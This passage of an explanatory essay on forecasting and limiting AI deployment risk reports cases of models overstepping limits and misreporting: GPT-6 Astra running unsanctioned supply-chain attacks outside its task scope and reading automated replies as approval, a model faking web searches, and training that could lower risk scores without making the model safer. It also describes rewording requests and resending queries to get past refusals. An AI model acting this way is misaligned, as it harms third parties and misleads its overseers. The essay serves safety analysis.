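In the ranges for behaviour frequency, the first figure is for 100 evaluation queries and the second is for 1,000, so the log-normal method got worse with more data. It underestimated the highest elicitation probabilities only moderately, but a normal tail falls so fast that it vastly underestimated how many queries pass a cut-off.

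Extrapolating from the highest scores is clearly better, but an error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of 50. The paper also reports that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average. The method gives no interval, so a developer could not tell which group a given forecast belonged to.

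The forecasts of worst-query risk were too low in 34% of cases. Jones and colleagues assume that an unbiased method would be too low in 50%. But the largest of n independent values exceeds the n-query return level with probability 63%, so forecasts made with perfect knowledge of Q(n) would be too low 63% of the time. The upward bias is therefore larger than the comparison with 50% suggests, though for safety it is better to overestimate risk than to underestimate it.

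In a smaller test that measured the harm more directly, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted how many contained the key word. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 when the highest value in the evaluation was used as the forecast. In 75% of the cases where the highest elicitation probability was below 0.5 in the evaluation but above 0.5 in the deployment, the forecast was also above 0.5.

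The method was also applied to multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, with varying instructions that set the model's role. Its error for individual questions was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. When ten questions were combined into one score, the two methods did about equally well.

### When the evaluation misses a kind of query

In each test, the evaluation and deployment sets came from the same pool, which came from one instruction. Real traffic is more varied. If it consists of categories A, B and C, and C makes up 0.1% of it, an evaluation of 1,000 representative queries has a 37% chance of containing none from C, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about 100. When the evaluation contains none, its ten highest scores describe only the tails of A and B, and extending the line through those scores would not account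 for C.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analysed this problem in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* and tested the worst-query forecast on real user prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and calculated the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 63, even though the deployment was only about eight times the size of the evaluation.

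They divide the forecast error into several parts. One is chance variation in the highest scores, which usually makes the forecast slightly too high when the points are placed on the line in the standard way. This probably explains some of the overestimates in Jones and colleagues' tests. Another part comes from curvature. The straight line gives values that are too low if the tail of the scores is heavier than exponential, and too high if it is lighter. A rare kind of query missing from the evaluation always lowers the forecast.

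If the common queries carry little information about the queries missing from the evaluation, no way of drawing the line can correct for the missing ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead train the model so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, this training reduced the squared error by a factor of about three and barely changed the model's other behaviour. It needs a large set of similar prompts, so it can't prepare the model for kinds of query nobody has thought of. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

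### Small changes in wording

Similar queries can have very different elicitation probabilities. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. To estimate each elicitation probability, they sampled responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model being tested and reweighted them by their likelihood under the original model.

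Ordinary rewordings that made no attempt to trick the model often changed the elicitation probability by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated elicitation probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, and the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised it to 0.28. This exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording because it compares one wording with the highest of 25 estimates. But direct sampling confirmed the general result. With 100 responses per query, 11% of the original requests in a sample produced a harmful response from this model, compared with 61% of their most harmful rewordings.

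An elicitation probability therefore describes only one exact wording of a request, so a benchmark that contains each request once can miss a wording that the model would answer. A user who is refused may soon find such a wording by rephrasing the request, without knowing anything about the model.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70%. If F(τ) is the proportion of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the estimated chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions agreed well with the results.

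However, the paper describes a random split of all the rewordings and does not mention keeping rewordings of the same request together. A random split has a 96% chance of putting rewordings of every one of the 309 requests on both sides of the split. On average, the evaluation set would contain seven or eight rewordings of each request. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar requests. Predicting the risk from new requests could be much harder, and testing that would require keeping all 25 rewordings of each request on the same side.

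The method also uses the observed proportions directly, without extrapolating, so if no evaluation query exceeds τ, the estimated chance is zero however large n is. Jones and colleagues' fitted line can give a nonzero estimate in that case, but it relies on an assumption about the tail.

### Forecasts checked after release

A simulated deployment can't show whether a forecast holds for real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared forecast rates of misbehaviour for several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models with the rates observed after release in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. To make the forecasts, they took conversations with an earlier model, removed the last response from each, and had the new model write a replacement. Another model then graded the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

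The proportion of bad replacements estimates the mean elicitation probability under recent traffic. This mean is a marginal tail risk, so the study does not directly test any of Jones and colleagues' three measures.

Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the forecasts got the direction right in 84% of cases. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, largely because many rates had hardly changed.

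The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the observed rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Over 10,000 independent responses, the chance of at least one case is 16% at the forecast rate and 97% at the observed rate. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that the change in users' conversations alone would have caused errors by a factor of at most about 2.5.

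The researchers registered predictions before GPT-5.4's release but revised them afterwards, before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected errors in two of the comparison figures, which made their method look less good. The result is more credible than a purely retrospective fit, but they no longer describe the method's advantage over OpenAI's usual tests as confirmed.

These are rates of common failures. OpenAI calculates that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure if the true rate is about three per 100,000. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest oversampling dangerous conversations and correcting for this afterwards, as in the earlier example with category C, but this works only if past conversations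 include the kind of query that causes the failure.

### Changes during use

All three measures treat the behaviour as present or absent, so they don't measure its severity. The forecasts for the 19 substances don't show which forecast matters most. Combining the substances into one behaviour would count a minor disclosure the same as a catastrophic one.

The forecasts also assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be very similar by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their highest scores, if the deployment is large enough. So if this month's traffic looks like last month's, that is only weak evidence that the tail is the same. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment from the highest elicitation probabilities seen so far. This would help with gradual changes,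 but a new kind of query could still do harm before the forecast was updated.

Users who adapt to the model's responses violate the assumption more directly. The formula for aggregate risk counts each query once. If users send query xᵢ kᵢ times, its factor becomes [1 − p(xᵢ)] raised to the power kᵢ. Someone who finds a query with an elicitation probability of 1% and sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of success. Such a user can also look for better wordings, so their chance of success can exceed both the aggregate risk and the worst-query risk among randomly drawn queries.

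If the model and its instructions stay fixed and it answers each query separately, its responses are independent given the queries, as the product formula requires. But a shared cause, such as a change to the instructions or a faulty tool, can alter the elicitation probabilities for many queries at once. In the GPT-5 data, the median change in misbehaviour rates within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Updates to the instructions and changes in what users asked may each explain part of this.

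Long agent runs are even harder to fit into these measures. An agent may take hundreds of actions after one request, and each can change the files or websites it encounters next. One can define an elicitation probability for the whole run, but it depends on the starting state of those files and websites as well as the request. Estimating it requires many complete runs, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

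Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using 120,000 recorded trajectories from coding agents inside OpenAI. When the simulator had access to the original files and past tool responses, a model trying to tell the simulated continuation from the real one was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulator lacked this information, the error rate was only 11.6%. This is encouraging for estimating common failures, but a simulated environment that looks realistic in most runs may still lack the rare circumstances in which an agent does serious damage.

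## Choosing the quantity for a deployment decision

The developers in the running example must choose a risk measure to decide whether to release their service. Their choice of measure depends on what the harm is like and what they can do once it has begun.

### The number of harms or the first one

The argument for the expected exceedance count runs as follows:

1. Every harmful response does about the same damage.
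2. The damage adds up, so two harmful responses are twice as bad as one.
3. The service keeps running after a harmful response.
4. Therefore the expected damage is proportional to the expected count, and the developers should limit the count.

The expected number of harmful responses is a suitable measure when the harms add up, as with wrong answers that each take up an hour of a user's time. It is less suitable for poisonings, because a hospital that can treat ten patients over a year may be unable to treat ten in one night. The expected count is the same in both cases, so it misses the extra damage from clustering. If the developers would withdraw the service after the first harmful response, the count can only be zero or one, and its expected value is the design-life risk.

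Design-life risk is the natural measure when the first event destroys whatever was at stake or ends the deployment, because later events then add no further harm. Jones and colleagues similarly want to know whether a behaviour will occur at all because a single failure can be catastrophic when the stakes are high.

Using the probability of at least one event makes sense only if later harms add little to the first, or if the deployment ends at the first event. People often justify this measure by calling a harm irreversible, but deaths are irreversible and two are still worse than one. Later harms add little after a dam bursts, but this is true of few harms that affect one person at a time. Ending the deployment at the first event requires someone to notice it, and developers may never find out that a model gave a user dangerous instructions. For harms that go unnoticed, the expected count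 is the better measure even when each one is grave.

When the acceptable risk is small and events are independent, the two measures are nearly equal, so the developers need to choose between them only if the risk is high or the harms cluster.

### An unknown mix of requests

One reason to use worst-condition risk is that the developers may not know which requests will arrive, or an attacker may choose them. No average is reliable in either case, but a limit on the risk in the worst condition still holds.

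This reasoning is valid, but its guarantee is per request, and an attacker also chooses how many requests to send. Limiting each account to 100 requests in category C keeps its chance of a harmful response at 0.7%, but an attacker with 1,000 accounts still has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one. A limit on worst-condition risk therefore also needs a limit on the total number of attempts, which is harder to enforce.

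The assumption that future conditions are unknown also fits attackers better than ordinary users, whose past traffic is known. The developers can therefore use the marginal risk for accidents among ordinary users and the worst-condition risk for deliberate misuse. The two kinds of harm then need separate limits, because the sum of an average and a maximum has no clear meaning.

### Expected loss

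All the measures so far treat a response that just reaches the harm level the same as one far beyond it. Expected loss weights each event by its cost, so it equals the expected number of harmful events multiplied by their average cost. It suits harms that vary in size and have a price. It assumes that the total loss is the sum of the events' costs, but the events don't have to be independent.

If the cost is proportional to the excess above the harm level, the average cost follows from the mean excess of the generalized Pareto distribution. The mean of a positive quantity is the area under its curve of exceedance probabilities, so

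mean excess = ∫ [1 + ξy/σ]^(−1/ξ) dy = σ/(1 − ξ),

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity and the shape ξ is below 1. At the harm level of 30, the scale in category C has grown from 2 to 7, and the mean excess is 7/0.75, or 9.3. In category B it is 2. A harmful response in C therefore costs nearly five times as much on average as one in B.

When the shape is 1, the exceedance probability is σ/(σ + y), which is close to σ/y for large y. Each doubling of y then adds about 0.69σ to the area under the curve, so the total area is infinite. When the shape is above 1, each doubling adds more than the one before.

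Any set of observed losses has a finite average, even when the model's mean is infinite, so the data don't reveal the problem directly. The average keeps jumping upward as larger losses arrive. Real losses have a ceiling, but with a tail this heavy, the mean excess depends largely on where that ceiling is. With a scale of 2 and a shape of 1.5, the mean excess is 32 if losses are capped at 1,000 and 359 if they are capped at a million.

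Category C's shape of 0.25 is below 1, so its mean severity score is finite, but the decision depends on the loss, whose mean may be infinite. If the loss grows like the k-th power of the excess, its tail has shape kξ, so a loss that grows like the fourth power has shape 1 and an infinite mean in category C. If the loss doubles with every few points of severity, its mean is infinite for any positive ξ. The developers therefore need a conversion from scores to losses, and it matters most at severities that nobody has observed.

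An infinite expected loss can't guide a decision. Cutting category C from one request in a thousand to one in a trillion would remove almost all of the harm but leave the expected loss infinite. Uncertainty about the shape parameter can also produce an infinite result. If shapes above 1 have any probability, as in Northrop and colleagues' analysis of hurricane waves, averaging the mean excess over the possible shapes gives infinity, even if the best estimate is finite.

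### Economic optimisation of flood defences

Hydraulic engineers have used expected loss for decades to decide how safe a dike should be. Voortman and Vrijling (2004), in *Optimal design of flood defence systems in a changing climate*, trace the method to van Dantzig, who developed it in 1956 after the Dutch flood disaster of 1953. He considered one cross-section of a dike, chose only its height, and assumed it could fail only by overflowing. A higher dike costs more to build but reduces the expected flood damage, and the best height minimises the sum of the two.

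Voortman and Vrijling apply the idea to a whole system of defences on the southern North Sea. Their construction cost is K·P^(−0.18), where P is the yearly probability of flooding and K is about 650 million euros. Making floods ten times less likely raises the cost by about half. The defences protect property worth 34 billion euros and yearly output of 14.4 billion. Voortman and Vrijling assume that the damage grows by 5% a year with the economy and inflation, and discount it at 7%, so each year counts about 1.9% less than the one before. Over an unlimited future, the yearly weights add up to about 53.

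If the climate stayed the same and a flood destroyed everything, including a year's output, with total damage D, the total cost would be

K·P^(−0.18) + 53·D·P.

Setting the derivative with respect to P to zero gives 53·D·P = 0.18·K·P^(−0.18), so at the optimum the remaining expected damage is 18% of the construction cost. Solving for P gives one flood in about 4,800 years. Voortman and Vrijling's full calculation, which includes climate change and repeated reinforcement, gives an initial value of one in about 5,300 years.

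They compare three strategies over 500 years, each with its best settings.

| Strategy | Yearly flooding probability at the start | Highest yearly probability later | Total cost, billion euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build once | 5.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 20.5 |
| Reinforce regularly, with a fixed maximum probability | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.61 |
| Reinforce regularly, with the probability optimised each time | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.56 |

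Building once is very expensive, and by year 450 a flood is almost certain every year. Those later floods barely affect the discounted total, because damage in year 450 counts about one five-thousandth as much as damage today. Someone who cares about the people living then would reject the result, even if the engineers had estimated the probabilities carefully.

A fixed maximum probability is the kind of limit regulators set, while the last strategy uses only expected cost. Their costs differ by about 1%, so the choice between them hardly matters here. But the analysts also chose the limit by minimising cost, and a limit chosen for other reasons could have been much more expensive. Voortman and Vrijling insist that the choice of strategy can't be left to the analyst.

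The method only partly carries over to an AI service. The damage from a flood can't exceed the value of what stands behind the dike, so its mean is finite. Nobody knows a similar limit for the damage from a harmful response, so the same argument doesn't show that its mean is finite. The calculation also adds up gains and losses that may fall on different people, since the company earns the revenue from category C but a stranger may suffer the injury.

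### Two systems in opposite orders

Suppose one system is expected to cause ten harms of severity 1, and another has a 5% chance of causing a single harm of severity 100. The next table compares these two systems and a variant of the first that has a 10% chance of a fault causing exactly 100 harms of severity 1.

| Measure | Ten independent small harms expected | 5% chance of one large harm | 10% chance of 100 small harms |
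|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 10 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Design-life risk | over 99.99% | 5% | 10% |
| Expected loss | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Chance of a total loss of 100 or more | below 10⁻⁶⁰ | 5% | 10% |

The system with the possible large harm has a lower expected count, design-life risk and expected loss than the system with independent small harms. But it fails a rule that allows at most a 1% chance of losing 100 or more, and the other system passes.

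Someone who prefers the small harms might disagree only about the loss assigned to the large harm. If that loss is more than 200, the small harms have the lower expected loss. A person who thinks that 1,000 deaths at once are more than 1,000 times as bad as one death could keep expected loss as the measure and assign a greater loss to large events.

Others would want the catastrophe limit regardless of the trade-offs. A company that causes a loss of 100 may go bankrupt before it has compensated anyone, whereas it could pay for ten losses of 1. If the loss is so great that no one is left to pay or to learn from the mistake, putting a price on it has no practical meaning. In the variant with the fault, however, the small harms occur together, and a total loss of 100 is twice as likely as with the rival system. Preferring small harms is therefore sound only if they have separate causes.

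### What AI developers' policies use

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes the policies of leading AI companies as protocols for keeping risks "at an acceptable level". This description doesn't specify which quantity should be acceptable, over what period or for which requests.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses capability thresholds. In August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company had preliminary evidence that its model Astra might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Partly for this reason, it held back its largest planned training run. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI wants mandatory national regulation that is also "capability-based".

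A capability threshold doesn't depend on a time period or a mix of requests. It resembles a worst-condition test, because it concerns what a model could do for someone who asked, however rarely anyone does. Its advantage is that developers can test capabilities before release, when they don't yet know how people will use the model. If a model can't cause a certain harm, no mix of requests will make it do so. But once a model has crossed the threshold, developers can't use the threshold to decide how much protection is enough, because the model has the same capabilities whether it is open to a few vetted testers or to everybody.

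Safety cases could fill this gap. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposes to require structured safety documentation, ideally at the level of a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

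Neither definition requires a probability. An argument can be structured and rest on good evidence without one, but the meaning of "acceptably safe" then depends on how the reviewers interpret it. The aviation criterion of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is clearer because it specifies an event, a unit of exposure and a fleet over which to average.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to public release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Access affects who sends requests and how many, so considering it brings the review closer to assessing deployment risk. However, this standard doesn't specify which risk measure to use, and protections that are sufficient for the average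 request may be insufficient for the worst category.

Legal definitions help specify the event. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the term "systemic" for both the catastrophic risks in California's law on frontier AI and the systemic risks in the EU AI Act. Assigning a probability to such a risk also requires a time period and a mix of covariate values.

### A rate of 29.2% in a simulation

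AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release and published the results on 28 September 2026. The model completed an unsanctioned attack on simulated software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the classifiers designed to block such activity.

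The 29.2% rate is conditional on a particular simulated task, with particular instructions, no classifiers and automated replies to the model. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated instruction to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, whereas a human supervisor might have refused permission.

To get from this rate to a deployment risk, one would need to know:

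- how many real tasks resemble the simulated one;
- how often the classifiers, sandboxes and monitoring would stop an attack;
- whether the model behaves the same way outside a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results;
- how much damage a completed attack would do;
- whether many runs would fail together;
- how many runs the percentage is based on.

The first two items alone can change the answer by orders of magnitude. In one invented example, one task in 100 resembles the test and the safeguards stop 90% of attacks, so the risk is about 3 in 10,000 per task. If instead one task in 100,000 resembles the test and the safeguards stop 99%, the risk is about 3 in 100 million. The 29.2% is compatible with both sets of assumptions.

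Even the ranking of the models depends on the tasks. In AISI's test, Astra was nearly five times as likely as Sol to misbehave. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports a different simulation, in which Astra received 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks and Sol received 73. These results are consistent because the tests used different tasks and counted different events.

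The mix of tasks could determine which model is safer overall, even if one kind of task is rare. If both tests had measured the same event and Sol had faced as many tasks as Astra, then by a rough calculation Astra would be the riskier model once more than one task in 320 resembled AISI's. The tests measured different events, so this threshold is an illustration rather than an estimate.

A conditional rate of 100% needs the same caution. In a later AISI test with safeguards disabled, Astra broke into a simulated, hardened company network in every completed run. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking this as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

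Incident reports, by contrast, describe real events but don't give their rate. When OpenAI published six cases of unexpected or unauthorised model behaviour in September 2026, it said they did not indicate how often such behaviour occurred, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

### A 5% limit for the running example

Suppose a regulator allows the AI service a design-life risk of at most 5%. The full service has a risk of 51% and fails. Without category C, the risk is about 4.4% and the service passes.

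The second result is much less secure than the first. A report to decision-makers should therefore specify the event, the period, the mix of requests, the dependence between requests and the uncertainty of the estimate. The next table gives these for the service without C and shows how much each could change on its own before the risk exceeded 5%.

| What to specify | Assumption behind the 4.4% | What would push the risk above 5% |
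|---|---|---|
| Event | At least one response with a severity of 30 or more | A harm level below 29.7 |
| Period | 10 million requests | More than 11.4 million requests |
| Mix | 9.9% of requests from B, none from C | More than 11.3% from B, or a filter that misses more than 1% of C |
| Dependence | Independent requests | Nothing, if each request's risk stays the same |
| Uncertainty | Category B has a shape of exactly 0 | A shape above about 0.003 |

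Dependence can't push the risk above the limit, because the chance of at least one harmful response never exceeds the expected number, which is 0.045 here. Dependence would matter for a limit on the number of harmful responses in a single month, or if one harmful response made others more likely.

The estimate of category B's shape is the weakest part of the assessment. Ten million requests produce about 990 responses from B above the threshold, which gives the shape a standard error of about 0.03, ten times the margin in the table. Suppose the developers consider shapes of −0.04, 0 and 0.04 equally likely, and adjust the scale so that the mean excess stays at its observed value of 2. The design-life risk is then 0.5%, 4.4% or 15%. The average of these, 6.7%, is the predictive risk, and the service fails on it despite passing on the best estimate.

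A regulator who sets a limit of 5% should therefore also say which of these figures must meet it. Otherwise, the developers could report whichever one passes. The report should show all the figures, so readers can see that the limit lies well inside the range of plausible values.

### Stopping after early warnings

The calculations so far assume that the developers decide once and then run the service for the whole period. In practice they can release the service, watch for warnings and withdraw category C if it looks dangerous. Suppose they withdraw C after its first response above some warning level and keep A and B in service throughout.

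| Severity in C that triggers withdrawal | Average number of requests before withdrawal or the end | Expected harmful responses | Design-life risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never withdrawn | 10 million | 0.71 | 51% |
| 30 | 7.3 million | 0.53 | 51% |
| 20 | 2.5 million | 0.21 | 20% |
| 15 | 0.7 million | 0.09 | 8.8% |
| 10 | 0.1 million | 0.05 | 5.0% |
| Withdrawn before release | 0 | 0.045 | 4.4% |

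Withdrawing category C only after actual harm reduces the expected count but not the design-life risk. Withdrawing it at a lower warning level works much better, but the developers lose the category sooner. Even withdrawing it at the first response above 10 leaves the design-life risk at 5.03%, just over the limit.

Some risk remains because the event that triggers the first warning may itself be harmful. In category C, a response above 20 has a 17% chance of reaching 30. With an exponential tail of scale 2, the chance would be 0.7%. Early warnings are therefore least useful for heavy tails, where a system can go from a mild problem to a disastrous one in a single step.

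The table also assumes that the developers score every response and act immediately. If they served another million requests before reacting to a response scoring above 15, the design-life risk would be about 15% instead of 8.8%. For an irreversible harm, being able to stop helps only if the warnings come before the harm.

OpenAI has used this option. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company found failures that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access, then added new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access. Limited use kept the number of exposed tasks small while the company was still learning. Help Net Security reports that when OpenAI put its largest training run on hold in August, it continued with smaller runs to gather evidence. Waiting in this way delays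 the work, but it can reveal risks that no calculation based on the earlier data would have shown.

A regulator could account for the option by limiting both the total risk and the risk up to the next review. The limit on total risk is still necessary because small risks accumulate over successive stages.

### The objection of false precision

Critics of numerical limits can point to the service without category C. The 4.4% figure depends on a shape parameter that the developers can't estimate closely enough, and it covers only the categories they have thought of. A tail model can't supply a probability for a kind of failure that is in none of its data. After its test of Astra, AISI concluded that a full assessment would require finding failures that earlier models had never shown, and Help Net Security quotes it as calling this an "urgent and open technical question". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra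 System Card* (2026) also cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Reporting a precise number can also do harm. Decision-makers who see an estimate of 4.4% against a limit of 5% may stop asking about the assumptions, and developers have a reason to look for assumptions that put the estimate below the limit.

Developers who release the service without a number, because they judge it acceptably safe, still assume a period, a mix and a belief about the tail, but nobody can check those assumptions. Only the calculation revealed the weakness in category B. Voortman and Vrijling faced a similar problem with van Dantzig's single cross-section, which they considered too simple for decisions about real defences. They used a more detailed model and still calculated the risk.

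The objection is strong when the result is close to the limit and weakens as the difference grows. If category C's shape parameter were 0.05 instead of 0.25, the full service would still have a risk of 7%, and withdrawing C would still be the cheapest way to reduce it. The developers can rely on that comparison even if they doubt the 51% figure.

They could also respond to the uncertainty by reducing the exposure. Halving the standard error of B's shape would require four times as many responses above the threshold, but limiting the first deployment period to three million requests would keep the risk without category C below 5% even with a shape of 0.04. They could then recalculate the risk with the new data before allowing more requests, counting the risk already taken towards the total.
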